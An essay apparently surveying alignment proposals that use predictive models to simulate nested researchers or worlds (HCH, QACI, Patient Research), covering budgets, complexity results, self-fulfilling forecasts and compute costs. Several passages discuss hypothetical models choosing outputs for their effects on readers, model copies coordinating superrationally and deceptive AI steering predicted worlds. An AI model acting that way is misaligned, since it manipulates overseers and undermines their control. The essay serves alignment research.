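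One remedy is to ask several times and take the majority answer. If three independent researchers are each right 80% of the time about a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But deterministic copies who receive the same question will make the same mistake, so asking again doesn't help. Several predictions of a world may differ by chance, which makes them somewhat more independent, but researchers who share an education and assumptions will still tend to make the same errors.

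Zhu's FAQ gives an example where dividing the task causes the failure. Someone wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group proposes increasing the number of views as a subgoal. A second group, which doesn't understand how views relate to revenue, competently pursues the subgoal by counting every view three times. A research tree could fail similarly if researchers in one world ask for a test that all known honest models pass, and researchers in another world deliver one that every model passes.

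Limits also create a risk when researchers don't say why they stopped. Researchers who look for ways to fool a test for deception may find none because the test is good, or because they had only 90 days. Researchers in the world above need to know which, so those who answer should report how much work they did and what they did not try.

### What limits cost in power

Cutting a tree short may also prevent it from solving problems it could otherwise have solved. How much this matters depends on what the nodes can share. Zhu distinguishes weak HCH, where people can only ask, divide and answer questions, from strong HCH, where they can also talk directly and use a common memory. He notes that most people use "HCH" for the weak version, while Christiano had come to use it for the strong one.

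The difference matters for tasks that require a lot of learning. Zhu asks how the HCH of someone who doesn't know calculus could design a rocket. He thinks this would be difficult for weak HCH, because each new copy starts without what the others have learned. In strong HCH, people could build up that knowledge in the common memory, although Zhu is still somewhat confused about the details.

Christiano considered a tree with ten levels and a branching factor of 10, in which each person has one day. His rough guess was that, with a suitable person, this might be enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers. A pointer is a short name for a stored text, and it lets people pass the text on without reading it. The commenter cousin_it doubted the estimate because one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. This doubt matters less for Earth-scale HCH,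 where a node has years and its own libraries and universities.

Ought shows why pointers help. Nobody can read a million items in 15 minutes, so without pointers we couldn't even give the first person such a list to sort. With pointers, she can pass on pieces she has never looked at. Pointers are compatible with the termination condition as long as every new question has a lower rank. Direct conversation is a bigger change, because two people could write to each other forever without asking a new question, so each message would have to count against a budget.

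Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) tries to measure this kind of power with the help of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. Four classes matter here, and *n* stands for the length of the question:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as *n*² or *n*³ steps.
- PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
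- EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time, such as 2^*n* steps.
- R contains all those that some program always answers correctly after finitely many steps.

Hubinger assumes that the human can reliably solve every problem in P but nothing beyond it. He places no limit on the power of the training procedure or the resulting model, and lets the human consult the model during training. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in that class, the human has a strategy that makes any optimally trained model answer correctly, even if the human can't check the answer. The results are lower bounds, so a proposal might be able to do more.

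A model that imitates one unaided human accesses P. Hubinger first proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. The proof uses the same strategy as the halting example, in which each person carries out one step of a program and asks the machine about the rest. Here the program is known to stop, so the number of steps left can serve as the rank, even if none of the people knows that number. Each question has to contain the program's whole memory, so this method works only for problems in PSPACE.

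Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), avoids this restriction by having people ask about small parts of the memory. To find the program's state and the symbol it is reading after step *i*, someone asks what they were after step *i* − 1, and which symbols were to the left and right. Questions about other places in the memory also refer back to step *i* − 1, and anyone asked about step 0 can answer directly. The first person calculates an upper limit on the number of steps the program can run and asks about the step at that limit.

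Here the step number is a whole-number rank that everyone can see, and the process certainly ends, but it may take a very long time. For a program with 2^100 steps, the step number has only 31 digits, but the chain of consultations has about 2^100 levels.

Hubinger shows that with pointers, strong HCH accesses all of R. Each person again carries out one step, but now passes on pointers to the memory on either side, so the questions stay short no matter how much memory the program uses. The number of steps left is still a rank, but it may be far too large to write out in digits, so a designer can't always supply a large enough counter in advance.

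All of these results allow enormous trees. Suppose instead that the total number of calls, and the length of each question and answer, can grow only polynomially with the length of the original question. Each person does a polynomial amount of work, so an ordinary computer could do the work of the entire tree in polynomial time. HCH is then in P, the same complexity class as a single human, although the tree can still do many times more work than one person.

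A limit on depth is less restrictive. Suppose Hugh wants to know whether the player to move can force a win in a board game with at most *n* moves left. For each legal move, he asks whether the opponent can force a win from the new position. This ends after at most *n* levels, and some games of this kind are as hard as any problem in PSPACE. If the questions stay short, a polynomial depth can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could work through the tree branch by branch and store only the current chain. Most experts believe that PSPACE is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. The number of nodes is again a problem, since ten legal moves at each of 30 levels lead to 10^30 positions.

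Commenters under Hubinger's first post questioned how relevant such results are to real people. One pointed out that sorting is in P, but no human can sort an arbitrarily long list. Another found the proofs less convincing than a similar one for debate between AI systems, because they have people imitate a computer step by step, which is not how anyone expects HCH to work in practice. Hubinger thought they could reasonably be read as something like analogies for how powerful the proposals are in theory. The proofs do show that termination is compatible with great power, though with trees that nobody could ever run.

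### Keeping the rule inside a simulated world

In Ought's scheme, the software that calls the human workers can also track the budget and refuse a call when nothing is left. If the inhabitants of a predicted world build their own predictive model, they have to track and enforce the budget themselves. The designer might start the prediction with a treaty that permits two further levels of simulated research. From then on, the treaty is a social norm, and people who may have good reasons to break it must keep it for as long as the research takes. A laboratory with a difficult question and no budget left could spend ten years on it, or secretly run a prediction and perhaps have an answer within a week.

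A complete ban would be easier to enforce. Under the chip restrictions in Jermyn's Patient Research prompt, inspectors who find a large computer know that something is wrong. A world that may simulate research on some questions needs large computers, which can also run the forbidden predictions. Inspectors would have to check what people ask and the number they attach to it. Jermyn doubted that people in a world able to run HCH would even restrict access to graphics processors, the chips that run large AI models, carefully enough. Restricting the questions people ask on them seems harder.

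Two devices from Jermyn's prompt could help. If chips refuse to run unsigned software, the authorities could sign only a version of the predictive model that lowers the counter automatically. Jermyn also stipulated that violations of the ban have no serious results. A designer could similarly stipulate that inspectors found no forbidden predictions behind the final report, though this condition also fits worlds where the inspectors missed one.

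The process can still end if worlds occasionally break the rule. Suppose each of the nine worlds in the budget example independently has a 10% chance of breaking the rule once, and each violation starts a full new tree of nine worlds with a fresh budget. Each tree then leads to 0.9 new ones on average. The process is still certain to end, but the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 trees, or 90 worlds instead of nine. If the chance is 20%, each tree leads to 1.8 new ones on average, and the process has a positive probability of never ending. The threshold is an average of one violation per tree, or a chance of about 11% for each world.

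The violations would probably not be independent, since the researchers in the new tree resemble those who started it. If a question is hard enough to make the researchers in one world break the rule, and they pass the same question on with a fresh budget, the researchers in the next world face the same temptation.

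## Separate calls, or one prediction of a world that makes them

A designer who doesn't want to rely on treaties inside a predicted world can keep the predictive model outside it. An ordinary program then carries each question from one predicted world to the next and stops when the budget runs out. This is explicit recursion, in which every consultation is a separate call to the model. In nested recursion, the designer makes a single call, asking for a prediction of a world whose researchers consult their own predictive model. The same tree of consultations describes both, but in nested recursion nobody runs the lower part of the tree, and the model has to predict its own output.

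### How a program carries the questions

Suppose operators ask a first world how to train a model that does not deceive its overseers, and they allow one level of consultation. They describe this world to the model and let it predict what the researchers there write. After a year of predicted work, the researchers send a sub-question, "How can we detect deception?", to an address that the operators have reserved for this purpose. The program then takes four steps:

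1. It stops the prediction and saves the text so far.
2. It lowers the counter from 1 to 0 and calls the model to predict a second world, which has received the sub-question and may not consult anyone.
3. It adds the second world's report to the saved text, as a reply that reached the first world's researchers by post.
4. It calls the model again to predict what those researchers do next.

The model never has to predict its own reply, because it has already received that reply as an observation by the time the researchers open the envelope.

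The model will still infer how the reply got there. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, an observation also changes what a model should infer about earlier times. If somebody finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there yesterday. Similarly, if a brilliant report arrives in the post, somebody or something able to write it probably existed beforehand. The designer can supply the true explanation, that another call to a predictive model produced the report. Otherwise, the model has to infer an explanation, which might be that a hostile AI wrote it.

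The program counts only the questions sent through it, so it can't block a call to a machine that a predicted laboratory has built for itself. The operators still need some reason why the predicted researchers have no machine except the one they reach through the program.

Separate calls also each produce their own version of the outside world. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a forum thread of short notes, the alignment researcher considered a predicted organisation in which copies of the same few people fill every role and hand tasks to their subordinates. The predictor has to learn only what these people would do with a given task from their superiors and given results from their subordinates. Kosoy first thought this was the safest way to get more work out of imitated people. She later withdrew the claim because the predictor would generate a new version of the outside world for each member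 of the organisation, and she didn't know how to make these versions correspond.

Kosoy was concerned with hostile AI, but the same fact can spoil ordinary research. Suppose researchers in two predicted worlds test the same training method, and it works in one world and fails in the other. Both results are guesses about an experiment that nobody has run. Researchers in a real organisation could repeat the experiment, but here a repetition would be another guess. Proofs avoid this problem because their validity doesn't depend on which world they come from.

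### One call for the whole tree

With nested recursion, the operators tell the model that the researchers in the first world own a predictive model, then ask for the final report. In the predicted history, the researchers read a reply from their own model. The operators' model has to fill in that reply, or at least predict what people would write after reading it, without any call to a second world.

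Hubinger and colleagues expect a language model to simulate the immediate surroundings of the people writing the text in more detail than distant parts of the world, because each further detail improves its predictions less. A second world's ten years of research affect the first world only through one document, and a third world affects it only through a document that influenced that one. The model would therefore probably guess what the second world's report looks like instead of simulating the research behind it. If it can guess a correct report, the designer could have asked for that report directly. Otherwise, the predicted researchers continue their work from a report that only looks right.

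The budget is again only a rule that the predicted people may follow or break. Nested recursion always returns an answer, because the model writes a text of limited length whatever it is predicting. Even if the predicted researchers would pass the question on forever, the model can still write a textbook attributed to them, although nobody at any level has done the research.

Christiano made a related distinction when he defined HCH. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. In P's prediction of HCH, P is given a description of the whole ideal process and predicts its final answer. Explicit recursion with a budget is a cut-off version of HCHᴾ. Nested recursion is close to P's prediction of HCH, with worlds in place of people.

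Separate calls and a single prediction can give different answers when P is imperfect. Suppose P correctly predicts what the person who had to multiply 351 by 5019 writes when she multiplies by 300, 50 or 1 and when she adds three numbers, but is unreliable at giving the product of two long numbers at once. With separate calls, P gets each part right, and the result is 1,761,669. If we ask P to predict HCH in one go, it may write a wrong product even if it can predict that HCH's answer would be correct, because it has to produce the digits without the intermediate steps. Hubinger and colleagues expect a similar gain when a language model reasons step by step in writing, since it gets more computation than in a single pass.

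Predicting HCH directly can also work better than running HCHᴾ. Suppose P has read a proof that the person has never seen. A very large HCH would eventually find one, so P can predict HCH's answer by reproducing the proof. At each node of HCHᴾ, P predicts only what the person would write. She doesn't know the proof, so with a small budget her copies may not find it.

A designer also can't judge the tree by how well P imitates one person. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* starts from the best prediction of a single person's answer that we should expect from a limited AI system, and argues that in general this doesn't give good predictions of HCH. One reason is that earlier nodes choose the questions in a tree, so these aren't a random sample of the questions people normally receive. Suppose P is wrong on only 1% of normal questions, but the researchers tend to break their work into strange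 technical fragments that fall in that 1%. Most of the tree could then be wrong even though P did well in testing. The post uses such predictions to get a useful HCH-like model of computation, which is not the same as an accurate forecast of the ideal process.

With explicit recursion, we therefore need a reason to trust every call. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about written reasoning, which we can trust only if we know what sort of reasoner the model was predicting at each step. In a tree of calls, a designer has to describe every world, not just the top one, carefully enough that the model predicts honest and competent people there.

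### Predictions that change what they predict

When a model predicts a world in which people read its output, the prediction can affect what happens. This problem also occurs outside simulations. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives the example of a model that forecasts whether a stock will rise or fall. Either forecast would come true if enough people traded on it.

Let *p* be the published probability of an event, and let *f*(*p*) be its actual probability once people have read the forecast. The forecast is accurate if

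*p* = *f*(*p*).

This has the same form as the HCH equation, and it can also have more than one solution. Suppose three laboratories decide independently whether to join a research programme, and the programme goes ahead if at least two of them join. Each laboratory trusts the forecast and joins with probability *p*. All three join with probability *p*³, and exactly two join with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), so

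*f*(*p*) = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

The accurate forecasts are 0, 1/2 and 1. A forecaster is right whether they announce that the programme will certainly fail or that it will certainly succeed, but in neither case have they learned anything about whether the programme is a good idea.

If the forecaster starts with 0.6 and publishes a correction each time, the forecasts go to 0.648, then about 0.716, and eventually approach 1. If the forecaster starts with 0.4, they approach 0. The forecasts end up at one of these extremes unless the first is exactly 1/2.

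Training the forecaster to score well does not help much. A common score is the squared error, which counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtracts the forecast and squares the difference. As long as the forecast has no influence on the event, a forecaster gets the lowest expected error by giving their honest probability. With influence, the expected error is *f*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*(*p*))*p*², which gives these values for the three laboratories:

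| Published forecast | Probability after publication | Expected squared error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.230 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.230 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The forecast of 0.5 is perfectly accurate, but it scores worse than the inaccurate forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6. The two forecasts that make the outcome certain score best.

In other cases the best-scoring forecast is false. Suppose a single laboratory follows the forecast 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, so that *f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The only accurate forecast is then 0.5, which has an expected error of 0.25. A forecast that the laboratory will certainly join leads it to join 90% of the time, so the expected error is only 0.1. A model that learned to minimise this error, taking into account its own influence on the outcome, would learn to exaggerate its forecasts because doing so makes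 people more predictable.

Hubinger and colleagues assume a myopic predictor, meaning one that makes each output the best possible prediction and never chooses an early output to make later ones easier. Such a model would not simplify the world to make next year's forecasts easier. But myopia doesn't resolve the laboratory examples, where a single forecast affects the event it predicts.

In the extreme case, a model predicts its own reply. The predicted researchers type a question into their machine, which is the same model with the same input, and the model must predict what appears on the screen. As in the relay, but with a predictor in place of the researcher, *f*(*p*) = *p*, so any output is correct. Ordinary training on text from older language models is different because that text already exists, so a prediction of it can be wrong.

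### What the model might do with several solutions

If several outputs would each come true if the model produced them, which one it produces depends on how it works internally. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* mentions preliminary tests in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, seemed simply to draw on how people usually react to its output. A stronger model might take the outputs that would come true and to which it already assigns high probability, then choose among them in proportion to that probability. This would probably not be very dangerous, because the result stays close to the normal course of events. In the stock-market example, the model might forecast a rise or a fall, but it would be unlikely to forecast something bizarre just because the forecast would bring it about.

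A model could also search directly for a solution of the equation, regardless of how likely that solution was beforehand. To show how this can go wrong, the post borrows a device from the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Suppose you can send a sheet of paper back in time, and you want the password to some system. You plan to try whatever is written on the paper you receive. If it works, you send the same text back, and if not, you send different text. A wrong password can't be consistent, since you would change it. The right password is consistent, but so is "Do not mess with time" if it frightens you into copying it out and sending it back, and that message may be a simpler solution than the password.

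Jermyn's argument against fixed points in *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* rests on this possibility. When researchers in a prediction use the model to predict researchers who use the model, he wrote, the model may try to produce self-fulfilling prophecies, which would create pressure to steer the future in particular directions, probably simple ones. We wanted text that people would be likely to write, but a model that looks for self-fulfilling text selects it for its effect on readers, which has no particular connection with truth.

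He therefore wanted to exclude every scenario in which predicted people query predicted copies of the model. Leaving the model out of the prompt isn't enough, since the predicted people will probably want to use it for the same reasons its designers do. If the designers add the condition that the predicted people never use it, one explanation for that restraint is that a deceptive AI controls events.

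Jermyn saw two ways round this, and neither fully satisfied him. One is to train the model only on data from before anybody could plausibly have built it, and have it predict a period that also ends before then. For example, a model built in 2035 might train only on data up to 2020 and predict the years from 2020 to 2025. The people in that prediction wouldn't have the model, and nobody would need to explain why. But they also wouldn't know anything discovered since 2020, and the designer would lose fifteen years of training data. Jermyn thought a cut-off before the internet would probably leave too little data.

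In this post, Jermyn allowed conditions only on observations that come after the training data ends, because he assumed that a model trained on everything may not cope with a description of a different past. For example, if the designer describes a history without an industrial revolution but aeroplanes appear often enough in the training data, the model may still predict a world that ends up with aeroplanes, by some very improbable route. Jermyn's rule is stricter than the one in Patient Research, whose invented history starts in the year 2000.

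Jermyn's other solution is an early event that keeps people from using the model, such as a worldwide shortage of graphics processors or a ban on generative models. A shortage explains why the researchers don't use this model and also makes other advanced AI less likely. He preferred this approach to conditioning only on the researchers never using the model, but thought it might still increase the overall probability of a deceptive AI.

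He had no such objection to sequential use, in which operators ask a question, read the answer and use it to write the next question. Explicit recursion looks more like sequential use than like the case he wanted to exclude. The predicted researchers do ask questions, but the program stops the prediction before a reply comes and inserts a real one. This argument fails when the model has to predict a reply that the program didn't supply, for example because researchers in the predicted world have built their own machine.

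### Several short futures, combined outside

Jermyn's alternative avoids consultation between predicted worlds altogether. Operators ask for many predictions of the next five years, or of a shorter period if five seems too risky, and combine the results themselves. He described three kinds of request:

- The operators ask what the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, will contain in five years. This gives them a lead of about five years without any invented events.
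- They add the mild condition that researchers spend more of their time on the parts of the problem that the operators consider most important.
- They ask what the researchers wish they had done instead. Jermyn's sample prompt introduces a post by Christiano from 2027 with the title "What I wish we had worked on 5 years ago".

The operators can run these requests in parallel. Suppose ten of the predicted futures pursue tests for deception, and in eight of them a respected researcher writes that the field should have studied training methods first. The operators might then ask for another ten futures in which more people work on training methods. They don't have to agree with the predicted regrets, but they have learned which approaches might be dead ends without spending five years on each.

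Jermyn noted that this resembles HCH but isn't recursive, because the people in each prediction don't consult predictions of themselves. They probably would, though, unless the designer prevents it. In an ordinary five-year forecast that starts once the model exists, people use the model, and some post what it tells them. The operators may also publish the predicted posts, and real researchers will then write something else. So even the request without invented events needs an early cut-off, a shortage or something similar.

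The more serious limit is the length of each prediction. A thousand separate five-year futures contain 5,000 years of research, but no idea in them has had more than five years to develop. Jermyn expected his approach to work well if alignment divides into many parallel sub-problems, and poorly if it needs a long sequence of results that build on each other.

Jermyn rejected the obvious remedy, which is to predict the research in stages. The operators would predict five years of work, tell the model that all of it exists today, and ask for the next five years. After four rounds they would have twenty years of research, and no single prediction would cover more than five. Jermyn's objection is that five years of research that suddenly appears today needs a cause, and a powerful AI is almost the only plausible one. The operators could state the real cause, that a predictive model wrote it,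 but they would then be describing a world in which people have the model and profit from it, and the model would have to predict what they will do with it next.

Acceptable sequential use differs in what the new prompt contains. In the example with ten futures, the operators keep the research to themselves and tell the model only that more people work on training methods, which could easily happen anyway. The predicted researchers in the second round therefore start again from today's knowledge, even though the operators have learned from the first round.

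### A model that ignores its own influence

A designer could instead try to train a model that ignores the effects of its output. Johannes Treutlein, a co-author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, discussed this kind of model, called a counterfactual oracle, and *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* summarises the idea. The designer evaluates the model only on predictions whose correct answer comes from a process independent of the model, such as text that people have already written. A model that adjusted its predictions for their supposed effects would do badly on such text, so training would discourage the adjustment.

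In the case of the three laboratories, such a model would forecast what happens if nobody reads the forecast. Suppose each laboratory would then join with probability 0.3. The programme goes ahead with probability 3 × 0.3² − 2 × 0.3³ = 0.216, and this is the only correct answer. But if the operators publish it, each laboratory joins with probability 0.216, and the programme's chance of going ahead falls to about 0.12, so the published forecast is too high. This design avoids having several self-fulfilling answers, but its single answer may be false as soon as somebody acts on it.

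The summary lists two other drawbacks. The designer can't use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, because the training signal must come entirely from existing text. The model may also perform worse when it predicts a future that contains the model, for instance one in which everybody uses it.

This second drawback is serious for nested recursion, where every predicted world contains the model. If the model's predictions assume that nobody reads its output, the researchers in the first world may write to their machine, but the prediction contains no reply for them to read. A counterfactual oracle therefore removes nested recursion rather than making it safe. It would suit explicit recursion better, since there the program supplies each reply as an observation.

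It is also not clear that this training produces the intended model. A model could take its influence into account but correctly calculate that it has none on text that already exists. It would make the same predictions in training as a model that always ignores its influence, so both would get the same training score. Their predictions would differ only later, when people read the output and act on it. Training penalises a model whose predictions wrongly assume that it can affect the training text, but a more sophisticated model wouldn't make this mistake.

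### A new model for each level

If the trouble comes from a model that predicts itself, the designer can train a different model for each level. Harth does this in a staged version of HCH, described in his comment under Christiano's post. P₀ imitates a person working unaided, P₁ learns to predict what she says when she can consult P₀, and P₂ learns to predict what she says when she can consult P₁. The stage number drops with each consultation, so a chain that starts with a person who has P₂ ends after at most three steps.

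Once the designer has trained P₂, one call to it replaces a tree of calls. If each person would ask ten sub-questions, three levels of consultation below the first person need 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 separate predictions for every new question. A model trained in stages needs only one. But it has to learn to predict directly what a person would say after all that consultation, and if it can't, it guesses. P₁ also learns from a person who relies on P₀, so she may repeat P₀'s mistakes, and P₁ then learns them as if they were correct.

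For an individual, the designer can collect real training examples by giving her P₀ and recording what she writes. Earth-scale HCH has no such data, because no civilisation has worked on alignment for ten years with access to P₀. The designer could only ask a model to predict one that had. The levels would still keep the model from having to predict itself, provided that the predicted civilisation has P₀ and not something better.

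In a discussion with Jermyn about models that help with research, Treutlein suggested a strict hierarchy of models that know their place in it. He was worried about superrationality, in which an agent assumes that others like it will decide as it does, and so chooses as if for all of them. Copies of a model could coordinate in this way without communicating. In a hierarchy, P₂'s output depends on P₁'s but not the reverse, and Treutlein thought that this would break the connection between their decisions.

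Jermyn replied that the problem already arises at the first step, because a model acquires instrumental goals whenever somebody asks it to simulate itself. It then has a reason to choose an output for its effects. This objection is strong against a hierarchy made of one model with different labels, but weaker against Harth's version, where P₀ predicts someone who has no machine. It becomes strong again if P₁ is so similar to P₀ that it can't tell which of the two it is, or if it doesn't believe the prompt's description of its level.

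Treutlein also expected it to be hard to keep such models apart in practice. Once researchers use them, model-written text gets into the literature, and models that never learn from the newest research may stop being useful. He considered training each new model from scratch on the latest research. The model would then see its predecessors' outputs before reasoning about them. He thought this might make coordination less likely, because the new model can't treat a text it has already read as something its own choice will determine.

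A commenter on Jermyn's post asked whether training in stages differs from conditioning as much as it seems to. Instead of telling a model that some research exists, a designer can train it to write such research directly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original predictions. Hubinger and colleagues count this training as another way to condition a model. If so, the model may produce the research by predicting a world in which such research is likely to appear, which again raises the question of who wrote it. Jermyn replied that he was pretty concerned about this.

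### Restarting the same researcher

Kosoy describes a way to get a long sequence of work without predicting the distant future. The model predicts what a researcher writes in a short period, such as a day. It then predicts the same researcher on the same day, except that she finds the first version's notes on her desk in the morning. She doesn't remember writing them. She reads them, continues the work and leaves new notes for the next version. Kosoy compares this to the film *Groundhog Day*, whose hero relives the same day but, unlike the researcher, remembers the previous rounds.

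She calls this amplifying by subjective time, and distinguishes it from amplifying by objective time, in which the model predicts the researcher far into the future. The restarted researcher may do years of work, but the simulated world never gets more than a day older. This avoids a problem that Hubinger and colleagues raise with long predictions, which is that a model trained only on past data may not generalise well to later dates. It also leaves less opportunity for a hostile AI to appear.

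As a tree, this is a single chain. The researcher in cycle 1,000 has notes from the one in cycle 999, and so on down to the first, who has none. The operators run the chain starting with the first cycle, so they can stop after any cycle and read what they have. Each call includes the notes from the previous cycle, so the model doesn't have to predict them.

The notes take time to read. Suppose the researcher works eight hours a day and spends two of them reading the notes. After 1,000 cycles, her copies have done 6,000 hours of new work, or about three years at 2,000 hours a year. To keep the reading time at two hours, each copy has to cut something from the notes whenever she adds something. Kosoy also mentions intuitions that are hard to put into words. A mathematician who has worked on a problem for three years often has a sense of which approaches are hopeless, and her notes may not convey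 it to a colleague who started this morning, even if that colleague is a copy of her.

If a researcher finds 999 days of her own work on her desk, the model might attribute it to an AI, just as it might when five years of research suddenly appear. Here, unlike in Jermyn's scheme, the operators can occasionally give the notes to the real researcher and compare what she writes with the prediction. If they do this regularly, such notes will sometimes appear on her real desk, and the model will have examples of how she reacts. In practice, the starting date would also move forward with the date outside, so that it is the same date for the real and the predicted researcher.

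Nobody can check a prediction of a whole world this way. The operators could restart a predicted civilisation every ten years and give it the previous one's library, but they can't give that library to the real world of the starting date and wait ten years to see whether the prediction was right. Restarts therefore suit the original HCH, with one person or a small team at each node, much better than Earth-scale HCH.

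Another of Kosoy's methods uses no notes. The researcher marks each day's work as a success or a failure, and the model shifts its predictions towards days she marks as successes. This is like running many attempts and keeping the good ones, except that it also keeps days when she wrongly thought she had succeeded. If she solves the problem on 1% of days and mistakenly thinks she has on another 0.5%, a third of the successes the model returns are mistakes.

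She suggests that a complete solution could combine all these methods in a virtual organisation whose members choose among them as they go. They would divide the tasks that can be divided and use restarts or longer predictions for the rest. With separate calls, a program could carry out each choice and count it against the budget, but the members would have to decide which tasks can be divided before doing them.

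## How large an Earth-scale tree would be

The designer of a tree of consultations must first decide how much work each node should do. A node could be one person thinking for a day, or everything that happens on a planet in five years. Small nodes take little compute to run and are easy to check, but a large node can work on questions that nobody could answer in a day.

### From one person to a planet

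Christiano's HCH has one person at each node. In a comment under *Humans Consulting HCH*, Harth described it as a family of schemes with two parameters, the person and the time she has to think. He didn't know whether any choice of person would let HCH produce superintelligent answers with an hour per node.

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) also use one person, usually for a day, but they start from a real exchange between an AI and its user. The AI sends the user a large file of random text. The user thinks about it for a day and sends a text file back, and the AI does nothing until it arrives. From then on, the AI's goal depends on what the user would have answered if the first file had contained something else, such as a question about human values. Each answer can become the next question, so a long series of hypothetical users can improve the same document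 until one of them starts his reply with an agreed phrase that means he has finished.

This resembles Kosoy's restarted researcher, who finds her own notes on her desk. Leake also lets the users request more complicated arrangements, such as fifty separate series on one question and a final series that combines their results. Most of the extensions Leake suggests make the node larger: longer intervals, groups of people who work together, video calls between intervals, and a calculator for which the AI runs programs that need a lot of computation.

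*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) describes an older design that already allowed for simulated worlds. Christiano wanted to specify a goal for an AI without listing what people value. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a procedure for finding those values. Christiano's procedure puts a model of a real person's brain in a hypothetical environment with unlimited computing power, where the person can think for as long as she likes about what the AI should do. He expected her to start by making the environment pleasant and creating some colleagues, who could be copies of herself, models of other people's brains, or people she reconstructs from simulations of worlds like Earth.

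Christiano claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the AI control problem. Readers criticized the conditions the person would work under. One compared the person to someone kidnapped, put in a box and ordered to spend the rest of his life on a moral question. He might become mentally ill after ten years, give a wrong answer out of spite, or use the unlimited computing power to enjoy himself and put off the question forever. Another reader thought it was far too hard for one person to build a productive society of simulated colleagues while keeping their own values from drifting.

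A predicted planet avoids much of this because its inhabitants already have families, colleagues and institutions. A team is an intermediate option between one person and a planet. Hubinger and colleagues hope a predictive model can produce whatever a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. They treat this as roughly the limit of what a designer can get by predicting humans.

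Suppose the question is how to detect deception in a trained model. A person with one day can read a few papers, think of a test and perhaps find a flaw in it. A team with five years can train models that deceive, try the test on them, and have some members try to fool it while others defend it. One member can spend three years on an approach that looks hopeless for the first two. A planet also has people the designer didn't know the team would need, such as a statistician who solved a similar problem in medicine. If the prediction covers thirty years, the planet's universities can train a generation of researchers who grew up with the problem.

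However, nobody can check a planet's answer against reality the way they could check one person's. A planet is also less likely than a person to stay on the question, because most of its inhabitants have never heard of it and elections, recessions and wars can interrupt the work. There are more places on a planet where a hostile AI could appear. And a designer with a fixed amount of computing power can simulate far fewer planets than people, so the tree has to be much smaller.

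### How much work the trees contain

Christiano's guess that HCH might get from no calculus to general relativity was about a tree with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day for each person. The top level has one person, the next has ten, and the tenth has a billion, so the total is

1 + 10 + 10² + ... + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 person-days,

or about 3 million person-years. Christiano added that most people aren't so optimistic. Like them, cousin_it was doubtful, and asked what a typical day would look like at each level.

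A person at the bottom of the tree, where 90% of the work happens, receives a question and must answer it by the evening with nobody to consult. Everyone higher up spends part of the day writing ten questions and reading ten answers. Albert Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea for general relativity in 1907 to the final equations in 1915, and he already knew calculus when he started. The tree has almost 400,000 times as many person-years, but it only works if people can divide those eight years of work into pieces that a newcomer can finish in a day.

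The same 3 million person-years would support 61 teams of 10,000 researchers, each working for five years. A tree of such teams with three levels and a branching factor of 10 has 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 nodes, so it would contain about 5.6 million person-years of research, roughly twice as much as the HCH tree. Its smallest unit of work is 50,000 person-years, compared with one day in the HCH tree.

If each node is a whole world of 8.2 billion people over five years, it contains 41 billion person-years, and 111 nodes contain about 4.6 trillion. But if only 10,000 people in each world work on the question, the amount of research is the same as in the tree of teams. The model also has to predict, at least roughly, about 820,000 other people for every researcher.

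This is still less than Jermyn's Patient Research requires. A single world that lasts 2,000 years has as many person-years as 400 worlds of the same population that last five years each. The Earth-scale tree with three levels is therefore between a quarter and a third as large as the prediction it would replace. A fourth level would add 1,000 worlds and make the tree almost three times as large as that prediction.

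### What it would cost to simulate everyone

To convert person-years into computation, we need an estimate of how much computation it takes to match a brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough, given the right software. His estimates from the brain's known mechanisms mostly lie between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, and he gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed.

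Five years have about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, so 10,000 researchers would take 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 1.6 × 10⁸ = 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations. The same calculation gives these costs for the other cases, if the population stays at 8.2 billion:

| What the model simulates | Person-years | Operations |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 researchers for five years | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| HCH with ten levels and one day per person | 3 million | 9.6 × 10²⁸ |
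| One world for five years | 41 billion | 1.3 × 10³³ |
| One world for thirty years | 246 billion | 7.8 × 10³³ |
| 111 worlds for five years | 4.6 trillion | 1.4 × 10³⁵ |
| One world for 2,000 years | 16 trillion | 5.2 × 10³⁵ |

Every compute estimate in the table would be 100 times smaller with Carlsmith's lower figure of 10¹³ and 100 times larger with 10¹⁷. The estimates cover only brains, not the laboratories, weather or computers around them.

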